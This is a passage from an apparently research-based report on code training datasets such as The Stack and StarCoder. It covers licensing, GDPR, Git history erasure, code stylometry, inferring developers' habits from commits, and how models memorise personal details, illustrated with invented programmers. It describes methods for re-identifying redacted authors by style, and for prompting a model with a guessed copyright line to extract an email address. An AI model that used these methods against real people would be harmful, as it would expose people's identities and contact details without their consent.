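Several people in the thread thought that the MIT licence already permitted training, and that programmers who object to some uses should choose a different licence. Others wanted language models to get better at Nix, the project's programming language. The contributor answered that training discards the copyright notices, and that Hugging Face shouldn't leave users to piece them together from metadata. Someone else noted that the MIT licence requires the notice only in copies and "substantial portions", and doubted that a model would often reproduce that much. These were programmers' opinions rather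 than legal advice, but the argument about notices seems stronger against the dataset than against a model, because the dataset contains whole files.

One participant promised to raise the matter with the NixOS steering committee. Nobody in the thread spoke for Hugging Face. According to its documentation, the company applied opt-out requests before releasing version 3 and will remove further repositories before each patch release.

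### What data protection law adds

Vosk's licence covers what other people may do with its code, but data protection law covers anyone whose details appear in the code, whether or not they wrote any of it. In 2023, Li and colleagues described the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as requiring organisations to have a valid legal basis for using personal information, tell people how they use it, and give them ways to have it deleted or corrected.

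Li and colleagues thought getting consent from everyone in a large training set would be difficult, and were uncertain whether another legal basis would apply. Hughes and colleagues also described the law as still evolving, and said BigCode had made its plans with help from legal experts.

The MIT licence can't settle these questions for people who didn't grant it. Vosk can let others copy her work, but she can't consent for Renn. A rule that keeps names in licence headers would at least apply mainly to people who had put their own names on their code.

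When an author asks for her own name to be removed, she can usually give up the credit a licence requires, because it exists for her benefit. This reduces the conflict between the two kinds of law. Removal is harder when a file has several authors and only one wants her name taken out. If each author's notice had its own field, the dataset's maintainers could delete one name and keep the rest, whereas removing the repository takes away everybody's credit.

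### Why Git makes erasure hard

Even if everyone agrees to remove a name, Git makes it difficult, because each commit's identifier depends on the author's name and on the identifier before it. Leaving out some details, the identifiers of three successive commits are:

id₁ = H(files₁, author₁, message₁)
id₂ = H(files₂, id₁, author₂, message₂)
id₃ = H(files₃, id₂, author₃, message₃)

H is the hash function that computes the identifiers. In a project with 1,000 commits in a single line, correcting the name in the 900th would change 101 identifiers, and correcting the first would change all 1,000.

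Everyone who works on the project must then switch to the new history, and links to the old commits may stop working. Copies that nobody replaces still contain the old name. Git works this way so that people can check that nobody has secretly altered a project's history. The hashes help to protect Vosk's credit from tampering, but they also prevent her from removing her own name without anyone noticing.

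Version 2 comes from Software Heritage's archive, which Lozhkov and colleagues describe as a Merkle graph. Such a graph applies the same principle to files, directories, commits and whole repositories. If the archive changed an author's name in one commit, it would have to recalculate the identifiers of everything built on that commit. The new identifiers would no longer match the ones in the original repository or in The Stack.

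Deleting the repository from GitHub may not help either. BigCode warns that version 2 can include repositories that are no longer on GitHub, because Software Heritage had already archived them. Release v2.1.0 removed those that Software Heritage listed as private or unreachable.

Git offers a partial solution for people who change their names. A project can add a `.mailmap` file, which tells Git to display a new name in place of an old one. Commit identifiers stay the same, but anyone who opens the raw commit can still read the old name.

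Correcting a dataset is much easier. Version 3 has no Git history, so Hugging Face could change the name in one file, or delete one repository's record, without affecting the rest of the dataset. But the record's commit identifier would still lead to the original on GitHub, where only the repository's owner can rewrite the history.

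## Can authors be recognised after their names are removed?

Removing Mirela Vosk's name from her files leaves her coding style intact, and stylometry can often identify a programmer by style when the list of candidates is limited. It is less clear whether a language model would learn to recognise Vosk, because the files it trains on are not labelled by author.

### Two programmers, one task

Suppose that Vosk and her invented colleague Jory Tannick each write a function to find the largest jump between neighbouring sensor readings. Vosk writes:

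```
def largest_jump(readings):
    biggest = 0
    for i in range(1, len(readings)):
        jump = abs(readings[i] - readings[i - 1])
        if jump > biggest:
            biggest = jump
    return biggest
```

Tannick writes:

```
def maxJmp(a):
  # pairwise diffs
  return max((abs(y-x) for x,y in zip(a,a[1:])), default=0)
```

Both functions give the same answers, but they differ in ways that software can measure:

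| Feature | Vosk | Tannick | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | Four-space indents, spaces around minus signs | Two-space indents, no spaces around minus signs | An automatic formatter |
| Word choice | `largest_jump`, `readings` | `maxJmp`, `a` | Renaming |
| Structure | A loop with a condition inside | One nested expression | Rewriting the function |

To measure structure, software converts a program into an abstract syntax tree, which shows how its parts fit inside one another. One branch of each tree looks roughly like this:

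```
Vosk:     function > for loop > if > assignment
Tannick:  function > return > call > generator
```

A researcher can then calculate how much each feature reveals about the author. The usual measure is information gain:

IG(A, M) = H(A) − H(A | M)

H(A) is the uncertainty about the author, measured as entropy, and H(A | M) is the uncertainty that remains once feature M is known. The feature's information gain is the difference, H(A) − H(A | M). With two equally likely authors, Vosk and Tannick, H(A) is 1 bit. If Vosk always indents by four spaces and Tannick by two, indentation identifies the author and its gain is 1 bit. If both use the same formatter, the gain is zero.

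### Experiments on contest code

*De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry* (Caliskan-Islam, Harang and colleagues, 2015) showed that a classifier using syntax trees could identify programmers on a much larger scale than earlier methods. The study used C++ programs from Google Code Jam, an annual contest. Since the contestants all solved the same problems, the classifier couldn't tell them apart just by the kind of software they wrote, such as user interfaces or network code.

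The main test used nine solutions from each of 250 programmers, with an average length of about 70 lines per solution. The researchers trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on eight solutions per person and used it to predict who wrote the ninth. From about 120,000 features, they kept 928 that were informative on their own. Of these, 44 per cent described structure, only 1 per cent described layout, and the rest were mostly word choices.

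The classifier identified the right programmer 95 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent for guessing. With 1,600 programmers, its accuracy was about 93 per cent (the paper also gives this figure as 94 per cent). Style also seemed fairly stable over time. A classifier trained on 25 contestants' code from 2012 recognised 96 per cent of their programs from 2014.

In these closed-set tests, the true author was always on the list. If Vosk had never entered the contest, the classifier would have attributed her program to someone who had. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues tested a partial remedy with 30 programmers, rejecting any answer that got less than 15 per cent of the trees' votes. The rule rejected all 420 files by outsiders, but also four correct answers among the 150 files by people on the list. With thousands of candidates, the votes would probably be more spread out, so the threshold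 would need to change.

Contest code may also be unusually easy to attribute. In a comment on *Anonymous programmers can be identified by analyzing coding style* (2015), Princeton CITP's blog post about the research, a former contestant said that all their entries used the same skeleton for reading input and printing results, and doubted that the method would do nearly as well on their other code. Later research supports this doubt. Ravich and Fire (2026), in *Stylometric Defenses Against Author Impersonation in Software Repositories*, cite two studies in which accuracy fell sharply on real repositories, where changes are often short and several people work on the same project.

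### Language models trained to name authors

In *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025) took seven language models already trained on code and trained them further on programs labelled by author, from a total of 463 developers. The table compares the most accurate model, DeepSeek-Coder, with an earlier neural network that learned from syntax trees.

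| Dataset | Authors | Earlier network | DeepSeek-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Jam, C++ | 20 | 90% | 100% |
| Code Jam, Java | 74 | 94% | 99% |
| Code Jam, Python | 66 | 71% | 98% |
| GitHub, C | 66 | 77% | 96% |
| GitHub, Java | 39 | 97% | 100% |
| LeetCode, six languages | 198 | 32% | 74% |

The GitHub scores look much better than the earlier results on real repositories, but they may partly come from recognising projects rather than authors. If files from one project were in both the training and test data, the model could have matched them by their subject or shared function names.

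LeetCode is a website for practising programming problems, and its solutions are shorter and more alike. DeepSeek-Coder's accuracy there was 63 per cent on programs of 51 to 100 tokens, about the length of Vosk's function, and 82 per cent on programs of 501 to 1,000 tokens. It was also more accurate on C# (95 per cent) than on C++ (72 per cent). Dipongkor and colleagues attribute this to many C++ programmers solving a problem in nearly the same way. Another likely reason is that only four people in the dataset wrote C#, so the language alone left few candidates.

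Ravich and Fire studied individual commits, using 398,505 of them by 4,474 developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. They trained a network to turn each commit's code changes and message into a list of numbers, v, so that commits by the same person had similar lists. The similarity of two commits is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

sim(c₁, c₂) = (v₁ · v₂) / (|v₁| |v₂|)

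They tested this on developers whose commits the network had not been trained on. In about 93 per cent of comparisons, a pair of commits by one person scored higher than a pair by two people. The messages contributed more to this result than the code did. That matters for StarCoder, whose developers removed the author lines from commits but kept the messages and the changed code. But kernel developers often work on one part of the system for years, so some of what looks like personal style may be subject matter.

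In 2021, attackers added a backdoor to PHP, a programming language for websites, in two commits under trusted developers' names. Ravich and Fire used the same method, without retraining the network, to rank PHP's commits by how much they differed from the supposed author's earlier work. Both forged commits ranked in the top 1.03 per cent.

Checking whether a particular developer wrote a commit is much easier than finding its author among everyone on GitHub. A hypothetical test might wrongly match only one in 1,000 pairs of commits by different people. If an investigator used it to compare an unsigned commit with one commit from each of a million developers, it would still produce about 1,000 false matches.

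### Code that someone has reformatted or rewritten

*Whitespaces Don't Lie* (2026), a paper on detecting machine-generated code, notes that attribution becomes less reliable when someone reformats, obfuscates or automatically standardises the code. The size of the drop depends on what changes. In a test with 62 programmers, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues got 98 per cent accuracy with all their features and 96 per cent with only the syntax-tree features. Those features don't depend on layout or comments, so a formatter alone would be weak protection.

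The researchers also tested software designed to make code hard to read. One program renamed functions and variables, altered comments and removed the spaces, but accuracy for 20 programmers stayed at about 99 per cent. A more drastic tool replaced each function with a small interpreter and encoded instructions for it to run. Accuracy on another 20 programmers fell from 96 to 67 per cent, still far above the 5 per cent expected from guessing. The programs it produced were unreadable and ran nine times slower, so this method would be useless for an open-source project or a training dataset.

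Some of an author's style may remain after source code is compiled into an executable file, the form of a program that a computer runs. Compilation removes variable names and can change the program's structure. *When Coding Style Survives Compilation* (2015) studied how to identify programmers from executable files.

AI offers a more practical disguise because it can rewrite code and keep it readable. Dipongkor and colleagues asked GPT-4o to alter LeetCode solutions in one of 28 ways, such as replacing one type of loop with another, and submitted the altered programs to LeetCode to check that they still worked. The changes fooled the earlier network 42 per cent of the time, and fooled all but one of the language models less often. Changes that affected more of the code, such as removing comments or adding print statements, worked best. All the changes were fairly small, so an AI told to rewrite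 Vosk's whole file in a standard style would probably hide her better.

If an AI writes the code, the style may be mainly the AI's. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) treats identifying the language model that wrote a C program as a separate task from identifying a human author. When Savenkov and his colleagues chose private repositories for CIDR, they rejected those that an AI seemed to have written with little human input, and a uniform style was one of the signs they looked for. As AI assistants write more of the code on GitHub, newer datasets may reveal less about individual programmers' habits, though they would still contain programmers' own comments and corrections.

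### Recognising the authors of papers

Papers provide different evidence of authorship than code does, since researchers mostly write about their own specialities and often cite their own work. Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to identify who wrote anonymised arXiv papers from the text and references.

References can reveal an author almost regardless of writing style. Suppose an anonymous paper on sensor drift cites five papers by Vosk, two of them obscure. A reader would suspect she was an author even if a co-author had written every sentence. Cutting the bibliography removes much of this evidence but leaves the surnames in citation labels.

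The subject is also a clue to who the author is. Perhaps only a dozen people in the world work on Vosk's kind of sensor, and nobody could remove that clue without changing what the paper is about. The Code Jam experiments kept the subject from affecting their results by giving everyone the same problems.

A paper's author list doesn't show who wrote which part, but the LaTeX source sometimes does. Authors define short commands, called macros, for things they type often. Vosk and Tannick might each have one for a change in temperature:

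```
\newcommand{\dT}{\Delta T}
\newcommand{\tempdiff}{\Delta T}
```

If Vosk writes ΔT with the LaTeX macro `\dT` in her solo papers and Tannick uses `\tempdiff` in his, the source of their joint paper shows who probably wrote each section. Both macros print the same symbol, so a reader of the PDF can't tell them apart. *Writing Patterns Reveal a Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams* used macros in this way to infer who wrote each part of a paper.

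Macros can also point to the wrong author. If Tannick starts a paper by copying Vosk's file, he copies her macros too, and he may use them in sections she never touched. Expanding macros before training removes this clue, but a researcher's subject and choice of references would remain.

### Does a language model connect the style to a person?

These studies show that code and papers contain enough information to tell many authors apart. They don't show that a model such as StarCoder learns who the authors are. Most of the researchers gave their systems work labelled by author, and a typical classifier of this kind learns by minimising

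−log p(author | code)

A language model is not trained with author labels, so if every mention of Vosk has been replaced with `<NAME>`, nothing in the training text connects her habits to her.

The model still has a reason to learn about style, because it helps to predict what comes next. If a file begins with two-space indents and one-letter names, it will probably continue that way. In terms of probability, a good predictor behaves roughly as if it were calculating

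p(next | text) = Σₛ p(next | text, s) · p(s | text)

where s stands for the possible writing styles. The model could become very good at continuing code in Tannick's style without having any name for it.

Dipongkor and colleagues think that training on large amounts of code makes language models sensitive to style. Their models, which had this training, beat a network that started from random weights. The comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the training because the models also differed in size and design.

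An owner's handle, such as the one in `mvosk/sensor-drift`, could connect a style to a person. When it comes before the code, the model learns to go from the handle to the style. Naming the author of an unsigned file F means going the other way, which Bayes' rule allows:

p(mvosk | F) ∝ p(F | mvosk) · p(mvosk)

Someone could try to identify a file's author by placing each candidate's handle above the code in turn, measuring the probability the model assigns to the code, and adjusting for how common each handle is. This might identify Vosk even if the model gave a useless answer when asked who wrote the file. None of the studies described here tried this on a code model. Handles that come after code, such as in a TODO note, would also train the model to predict handles from the code before them.

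A stable pseudonym could have a similar effect. A model trained on CIDR might learn the habits of `Person_4e1b90c7a25d` without learning that she is Vosk, but a missed name near the pseudonym could then identify her. Savenkov's team relies on data use agreements to guard against recognition by style.

The third possibility is that a model links an author's files by their style, without a handle or pseudonym. When developers join several of Vosk's files into one training text, as they did for StarCoder2, the model can use the first file's style to predict the second. The model doesn't need to retain information about her afterwards, but someone can still give it a signed file and an unsigned one and ask it to compare them.

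In *I Can Find You in Seconds!*, Choi, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested whether general language models from 2024 could tell if the same person had written two programs, without training them to recognise authors. The models judged 200 pairs of Code Jam programs. With the best instructions, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro were right about 89 per cent of the time. The older GPT-3.5 averaged only 54 per cent, so newer models may do better still.

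The researchers then gave GPT-4o and Gemini one labelled file from each of 500 GitHub authors and asked who had written another file. Because 500 files wouldn't fit into one prompt, they ran a tournament in groups of up to 12, and the best match in each group went through to the next round. The models chose the right author about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 0.2 per cent for random guessing. The code was from May to October 2024, which made it less likely that the models had trained on it. Each repository had a single contributor, though, so if the two files came from the same repository, shared project names could have helped the models match them.

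Someone with a signed sample of Vosk's code might therefore be able to use a model to recognise her redacted files, even if her name had been deleted from the model's training data. The result is weaker evidence about domain models trained from scratch, because GPT-4o and Gemini were trained on far more than code. Several smaller general models did little better than chance, so learning to predict text doesn't by itself guarantee this ability.

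## What do these records show about how people behave?

Researchers have used Git histories and GitHub conversations to study when programmers work, who they are and how they treat one another. Much of this research depends on dates, names and email addresses. Model developers often remove these details before training, so the training data contains less evidence about human behaviour than the original archives.

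### When do programmers work?

Claes, Mäntylä and colleagues (2018), in *Do Programmers Work at Night or During the Weekend?*, studied more than 700,000 commits from 86 open-source projects at the Mozilla and Apache foundations and from one Finnish company. For each project, they found the eight-hour stretch of the weekday with the most commits. The median stretch began at 10:03, and in about 90 per cent of projects it ran from 10:00 to 18:00, give or take an hour.

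The researchers then compared the 1,108 most active developers. They described each one with 168 numbers, one for every hour of the week:

share(h) = commits in hour h / all commits by that developer

A clustering program sorted the developers into three groups by their weekly work patterns. Two of the groups, which together included 66 per cent of the developers, kept ordinary office hours. The third group worked mostly from noon to midnight, including at weekends.

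When developers work seems to depend partly on whether they are paid. Among the most active Firefox developers, Mozilla employed 90 per cent of those who kept most closely to office hours, but only half of those who worked mainly outside them.

Over months, commit timestamps seem to show reliably when people work, though a single timestamp doesn't show how long the work took. Commits dipped at lunchtime, which staff at the Finnish company confirmed was 11:00 there. When the researchers calculated the start of the company's working day from chat logs and from commits, the two results were within 15 minutes of each other.

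Individual habits are harder to infer. A developer who uses a work address by day and a personal one at night may look like two people with opposite routines. In *Understanding Open Source Contributor Profiles in Popular Machine Learning Libraries* (2024), time zone was the main factor separating people who contributed during working hours from those who contributed after hours. Some contributors in Europe, Africa and Asia may work late to overlap with colleagues in the Americas, so a late commit doesn't necessarily mean someone likes working at night.

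Weekend activity also varies between projects, even within one organisation. According to *Abnormal Working Hours* (2017), Mozilla's Firefox received 24 per cent as many issue comments on a weekend day as on a weekday, but its phone system, Firefox OS, received only 12.2 per cent as many.

AI tools make the timestamps harder to interpret. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed developers at one company, whose share of activity at unusual hours rose from 7 to 11 per cent after they adopted AI. The estimated effect on a given developer was smaller, about 2 percentage points. Even that probably overstates the change in working time, because developers who produce more commits and reviews also leave more timestamps.

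Commit timestamps may be poor evidence of anyone's daily routine when software agents write the code. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) describes a project with 373 commits across 52 sessions totalling 137 hours. The coding agents did not keep to eight-hour shifts.

### Guessing gender and region from a name

*Worldwide Gender Differences in Public Code Contributions* (Rossi and Zacchiroli, 2022) analyses 2.2 billion commits from Software Heritage. It counts 43 million authors, treating each combination of name and email address as a separate person.

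To guess an author's gender, their software split the full name into parts and looked up each part in a list of first names. It assigned a gender if a majority of the parts pointed the same way. To guess the region, it used the commit's time zone together with the name:

score(region) = Σ population(place) × frequency(name part, place)

The sum covers every part of the name and every place in the region where the local time matched the commit's time zone. The time zone of Mirela Vosk's fictional commit, one hour ahead of Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), fits both Germany and Nigeria in March. If "Mirela" and "Vosk" were more common in the European countries with that time than in the African ones, Europe would get the higher score.

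Women made up 13.5 per cent of the authors whose gender the software could guess and wrote 8.1 per cent of the commits. These figures are approximate, since the paper's lay summary swaps the two percentages and its author counts don't add up. Women's share grew in most regions over the 12 years to 2020, but their share of active authors fell in every region in 2020. Rossi and Zacchiroli suspect that school closures during the pandemic left women with more of the childcare. Their data can't confirm this, because commits don't record why someone stopped contributing.

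The software couldn't assign a gender to 35.9 per cent of authors, who wrote about half the commits. It also made mistakes, such as classing "Eli", a man's name in Hebrew, as female. One author it labelled a woman, with 495,785 commits, was probably a bot or someone submitting other people's work. A list that sorts names into male and female also can't identify non-binary programmers.

The time zones recorded in commits are also sometimes wrong. In 2000, 96 per cent of commits had a UTC offset of zero, often because someone had moved an old project into Git or set up a computer incorrectly. For these commits, the researchers relied on country endings in email addresses, such as ".uk".

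Rossi and Zacchiroli say their guesses are meaningful for large groups but not for individuals. They trust the trends more than the percentages because they use the same method every year. That is reasonable, but a trend could still be misleading if more programmers joined from countries whose names the software handles badly.

### Personality from email

Estimating personality from text is even less reliable. *A large-scale, in-depth analysis of developers' personalities in the Apache ecosystem* (Calefato, Lanubile and Vasilescu, 2019) used the mailing-list emails of 211 developers and a commercial service, IBM Personality Insights, to score each developer on the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

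The developers fell into three groups. The researchers described 76 as calm, cautious and easy-going, 80 as antagonistic introverts, and 55 as "intense". The intense group had the highest average scores on all five traits. Scores did not differ significantly between the earlier and later halves of a developer's emails, or between core members and occasional contributors. Developers with higher openness scores were more likely to contribute code.

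Two of the same researchers, Calefato and Lanubile, later tested this approach in *Using Personality Detection Tools for Software Engineering Research* (2021). They compared the scores from several tools with questionnaires that Apache developers had filled in about themselves. The tools' scores did not match the questionnaire results or each other. When the researchers repeated two earlier studies with a different tool, they generally failed to reproduce the results.

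The three groups may therefore reflect IBM's software as much as the developers. Stable scores don't rule this out, because a tool that makes the same error about someone's writing every month will also give stable scores. Stylometry has better support, since researchers can check whether it identifies the right author.

### Rudeness and disagreement

In *The Landscape of Toxicity*, Sarker, Turzo and Bosu (2025) examined 101.5 million comments on pull requests in 2,828 GitHub projects. They used ToxiCR, a classifier made for conversations between programmers, to find toxic comments, and checked a sample of 600 by hand. Profanity was the most common form of toxicity, followed by trolling and insults. Gaming projects were seven times as toxic as others, while projects with corporate sponsors were less toxic than those without. People who had written toxic comments before were more likely to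 write them again and to be targets of them.

Profanity may top the list partly because classifiers recognise swear words easily. Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026) point out in *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* that rudeness on GitHub often takes subtler forms, such as a condescending review or a dismissive reply to a newcomer. They tested a 120-billion-parameter language model on 898 conversations that people had already labelled. It recognised all 696 harmless conversations but only 101 of the 202 toxic ones.

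Rahman and colleagues used a smaller language model to label more than 124,000 conversations as toxic or not and to score each one for eight qualities, including dismissiveness and rising tension. A second program used the scores to flag likely mistakes for people to review.

The second program flagged 80 of the 898 labelled conversations. Its published precision and recall imply that about 54 of these were real mistakes, out of a total of 78. Correcting those 54 would leave about 24 wrong labels, or just under 3 per cent. That error rate is low for a set in which more than a fifth of the conversations are toxic, but it could noticeably distort an estimate of how common toxicity is in ordinary conversations, where it is probably much rarer.

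Tension that grew over the conversation without open insults was the best sign that the language model had made a mistake. Toxicity of this kind depends on the order of the comments. Rahman and colleagues cite an earlier study of 205 issues that project maintainers had locked, which found that many toxic discussions started with a misunderstanding or a disagreement about code and then escalated.

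Most conversations between programmers are less dramatic. *SentTrack* (2026), a system for finding stalled discussions on GitHub, sorts comments into agreeing, building on an idea, chatting, offering a different view and asking for more. Suppose Jory Tannick objects to Vosk's fix. Vosk asks what readings he used, he adds a test, and she accepts it. This exchange shows how two people settled a disagreement, and a model could learn from it without knowing who they were.

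### What StarCoder's training text keeps

In a fictional example, the archive shows that Vosk committed a bug fix at 23:42 on a Friday. StarCoder's commit format leaves out authors and dates, so the model would receive her apology for the late push but not the time, and it couldn't use author details to link this commit to her others.

Removing the timestamps could also skew what a model learns about working hours. People are more likely to mention the time when it is unusual, so a programmer might write "fixed at 3 am, sorry" but would rarely write "fixed at 10:30". A model that learned from such messages might overestimate how common night work is.

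Wording varies slightly with the time of day. Claes and colleagues found the informal phrase "back out", meaning to undo a change, in 1.24 per cent of Firefox commit messages written outside office hours and 0.57 per cent of those written during office hours. They think developers were more often undoing their own work outside office hours. But the phrase is too rare to show when someone wrote a particular message.

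StarCoder's issue format keeps more social information because Li and colleagues numbered the participants in each thread. A model can track who changed position during an argument, but without dates it can't determine whether a reply took minutes or months.

The table shows what each format could include, not how often it does so. The Stack v3 column covers only the contents of files in the training edition.

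| Signal | StarCoder commits | StarCoder issues | The Stack v3 files | Papers without comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time of day | Only if someone mentions it | Only if someone mentions it | Only if someone mentions it | Only if someone mentions it |
| Identity over time | Style, or a handle left in the text | Participant numbers within one thread | Style, or a handle left in the text | Surnames in citations and text |
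| Dispute and persuasion | Reasons for a change | Objections and replies in order | Occasional remarks in comments | Arguments for and against other work |
| Admission of error | The faulty code, an explanation and the fix | Apologies and corrected claims | Notes about known faults | Stated limitations |
| Requests | Occasional | Fault reports and requests for features | TODO notes and instructions | Calls for further research |
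| Humour | In messages | In comments | In comments and variable names | Occasional |
| Assumptions about users | Changes to rules and wording | Complaints from users | Forms, prices, permissions and messages | Descriptions of study participants |

Commits are unusually good evidence of how people handle their mistakes, because a single commit can contain the mistake, the programmer's description of it and the correction. The Stack v3 lacks this evidence because it has no commit history, but its code still contains programmers' assumptions about users.

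StarCoder's developers added the repository's number of stars, grouped into five ranges such as 10–100, to the start of one in five code files. A model could use this to learn what kind of code other programmers like.

### What programs assume about people

Programs contain information about human life because people use them. Software that handles dates, for example, relies on a time zone database that records when governments changed their clocks. Rossi and Zacchiroli used this database to work out where a commit might have come from. On 1 January 2012, an offset of UTC+4 matched both Azerbaijan and the United Arab Emirates, but by August Azerbaijan had moved to summer time and no longer matched.

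An ordinary business program can contain a wider range of knowledge about how people behave. The invented file below is part of a booking system for a public swimming pool. It names no real or fictional person, so a perfect detector of personal information would leave it unchanged.

```
CLOSED = ["25 December", "1 January"]
REQUIRED = ["first_name", "last_name", "date_of_birth",
            "emergency_contact"]
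OPTIONAL = ["title", "phone"]

def price(age, day, hour):
    if age < 5:
        return 0.00
    if age >= 65 and day != "Saturday":
        return 3.50
    if hour < 8:
        return 4.00
    return 6.00

def can_see_medical_notes(user, swimmer):
    if user.role == "lifeguard":
        return user.on_duty
    return user == swimmer or (
        user == swimmer.parent and swimmer.age < 16)

CANCEL = "Are you sure? You will lose your place."
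FULL = "Sorry, this session is full. Join the waiting list?"
```

The list of closing days shows that people stop work for certain holidays. The form shows that swimmers can get hurt and that someone else may need to know. Whoever wrote the form also assumed that everyone has a first name and a last name. Rossi and Zacchiroli avoided that assumption because the distinction between first and last names doesn't make sense in every culture.

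Young children swim free, and older people get a discount except on Saturdays, presumably because the pool is busy then. The low price before eight in the morning may be meant to attract people on their way to work.

Under the access rule, a lifeguard can read a swimmer's medical notes only while on duty, and a parent loses access when the child turns 16. The programmer must have thought that some people would look at information they didn't need, and that teenagers should have some privacy from their parents.

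The last two messages deal with feelings as well as bookings. Whoever wrote the first assumed that people press buttons by mistake and care about losing something they already have. In the second, the writer apologises, although nobody has done anything wrong, and offers the disappointed swimmer another option.

A human reader knows many of these explanations from experience. A model trained only on code would be exposed to the rules but would have to infer the reasons from other programs, comments and documents. It might learn that prices often change at 65 without learning anything about retirement.

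The rules also show what a programmer expected people to do, which may not be what they did. If parents complained and the pool raised the age limit for medical notes from 16 to 18, a commit message might record the dispute. The Stack v3 would contain only the new limit, unless a comment explained the change.

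## What decides whether a model learns about a particular person?

Suppose the copyright line in Mirela Vosk's invented file passes every filter and enters a model's training data with her name and email address intact. The model may still learn nothing lasting about her. That depends mainly on how often her name appears and in how many different settings, though model size and timing also matter. Researchers have studied these effects by training small models from scratch on invented people, which lets them control exactly what each model could learn.

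### Completing a line and answering a question

Here are two ways to ask a model for Vosk's address:

```
Copyright (c) 2019 Mirela Vosk <
What is Mirela Vosk's email address?
```

A model can complete the first line by memorisation alone. To answer the question, it must have linked the address to Vosk herself, so that it can produce the address after wording that never appeared in training. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *How do language models learn facts?*, reserving the word "knowledge" for information that a model can use whatever form it came in.

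If a model has memorised Vosk's copyright line, anyone who can guess how the line begins can get her address from the model. Most copyright lines look alike, so the beginning is easy to guess. Someone who asks a chatbot an ordinary question would get the address only if the model had learned the more general link between her name and the address.

A correct answer can also be a guess, since many addresses consist of a first name, a surname and an employer's domain. For this reason, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, don't accept a model's output as proof of memorisation. They compare the model with a reference model, which represents general knowledge of the language:

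memorised bits = log₂ (p_model / p_reference)

If the reference model gives Vosk's address a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the trained model gives it 1 in 2, the trained model has memorised about 9 bits of it.

### A hundred thousand invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested how memorisation turns into usable knowledge. They invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. They then wrote biographies of six sentences, one per fact, using about 50 templates for each kind of fact. In the simplest version, each person had one biography and the facts always came in the same order.

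They trained a 124-million-parameter model from random weights on the biographies alone. Then they fine-tuned it (trained it a little further) on questions and answers about half of the people, to teach it the question format, and tested it on questions about the other half.

| Biographies in the training data | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One per person, facts in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One wording, sentences in five different orders | 70% |
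| Five wordings, facts in a fixed order | 41% |
| Five wordings, sentences shuffled | 96.6% |

The model in the first row had stored the biographies almost perfectly. During training, it predicted the first token of each fact correctly more than 99 per cent of the time, yet it could answer almost no questions about them. A model more than five times as large did no better after 1,350 passes through the data.

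To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read facts from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. With one fixed biography per person, a classifier could identify the employer only about 2 per cent of the time until just before the employer's name appeared. The model had apparently learned to predict the employer from the whole passage before it. With five varied biographies, the classifier succeeded almost every time as soon as it had the person's name. The difference looks roughly like this:

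```
Fixed:   name + birth date + birthplace + university + subject > employer
Varied:  name > employer
```

Birth dates were a partial exception. The model answered 33 per cent of questions about them even with fixed biographies, because the birth date always came straight after the name. An email address in a copyright line also comes straight after the name, so a model might link the two more easily than it links most other facts to a name. A model is much less likely to link Leo's illness to Vosk, because StarCoder's commit format leaves out the author line and the message never mentions her.

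When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into the main training, without rewriting any biographies, accuracy on questions about the other half rose to 86.6 per cent. Code corpora also contain many questions and answers, from Stack Overflow and GitHub issues, but few ask for details about a person.

The other change added a second group of 100,000 "celebrities", each with five varied biographies. Accuracy on the original group, who still had one fixed biography each, rose from 4.4 to 86.8 per cent. Adding general text from books and Wikipedia didn't have this effect, so the extra data had to resemble the biographies. If the effect carries over to code, training on data about well-documented maintainers could make it easier to extract facts about obscure contributors whose details appear in a similar format.

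### How often does a name have to appear?

Real corpora mention most people only a few times. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) tested general language models on quiz questions and counted the training documents that named both the subject and the answer of each question. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25 per cent of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55 per cent when there were 10,000.

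People who could read the relevant text did best on the rare questions, so these questions don't seem to be simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also retrained a 4.8-billion-parameter model from scratch without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. It did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents, which suggests that those documents had made the original model more accurate.

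When the subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents that named only one of them no longer predicted accuracy. So a thousand files that mention Vosk without her address would do little to teach a model the address.

Larger models learn more from the same number of documents. On questions with over 100,000 relevant documents, the full BLOOM model was more than four times as accurate as its 560-million-parameter version. But Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model might need about a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts. This estimate is very uncertain because it extends a trend to models more than 5,000 times the size of any they tested. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a review of later work, describes persistent failures on rare facts.

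The increase may not be smooth either. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) describes thresholds in model size and in the share of training data that contains the facts. The threshold frequency is related to model size by a power law. A name too rare for one model to learn could therefore be common enough for a larger one.

The training objective helps explain why repetition matters so much. Suppose a model that hasn't learned Vosk's address needs 30 bits to predict it. If the address occurs once in the corpus, learning it would reduce the total loss by at most 30 bits per pass. If it occurs in 3,000 files, the reduction is up to 90,000 bits, and each occurrence also gives the training software another chance to adjust the weights.

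In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured the effect with up to 20 million invented people. Models stored about 2 bits of facts per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, but only 1 bit after 100. Each statement of a fact counts as one exposure, so a single pass through a corpus can provide 1,000 exposures if 1,000 files state the fact.

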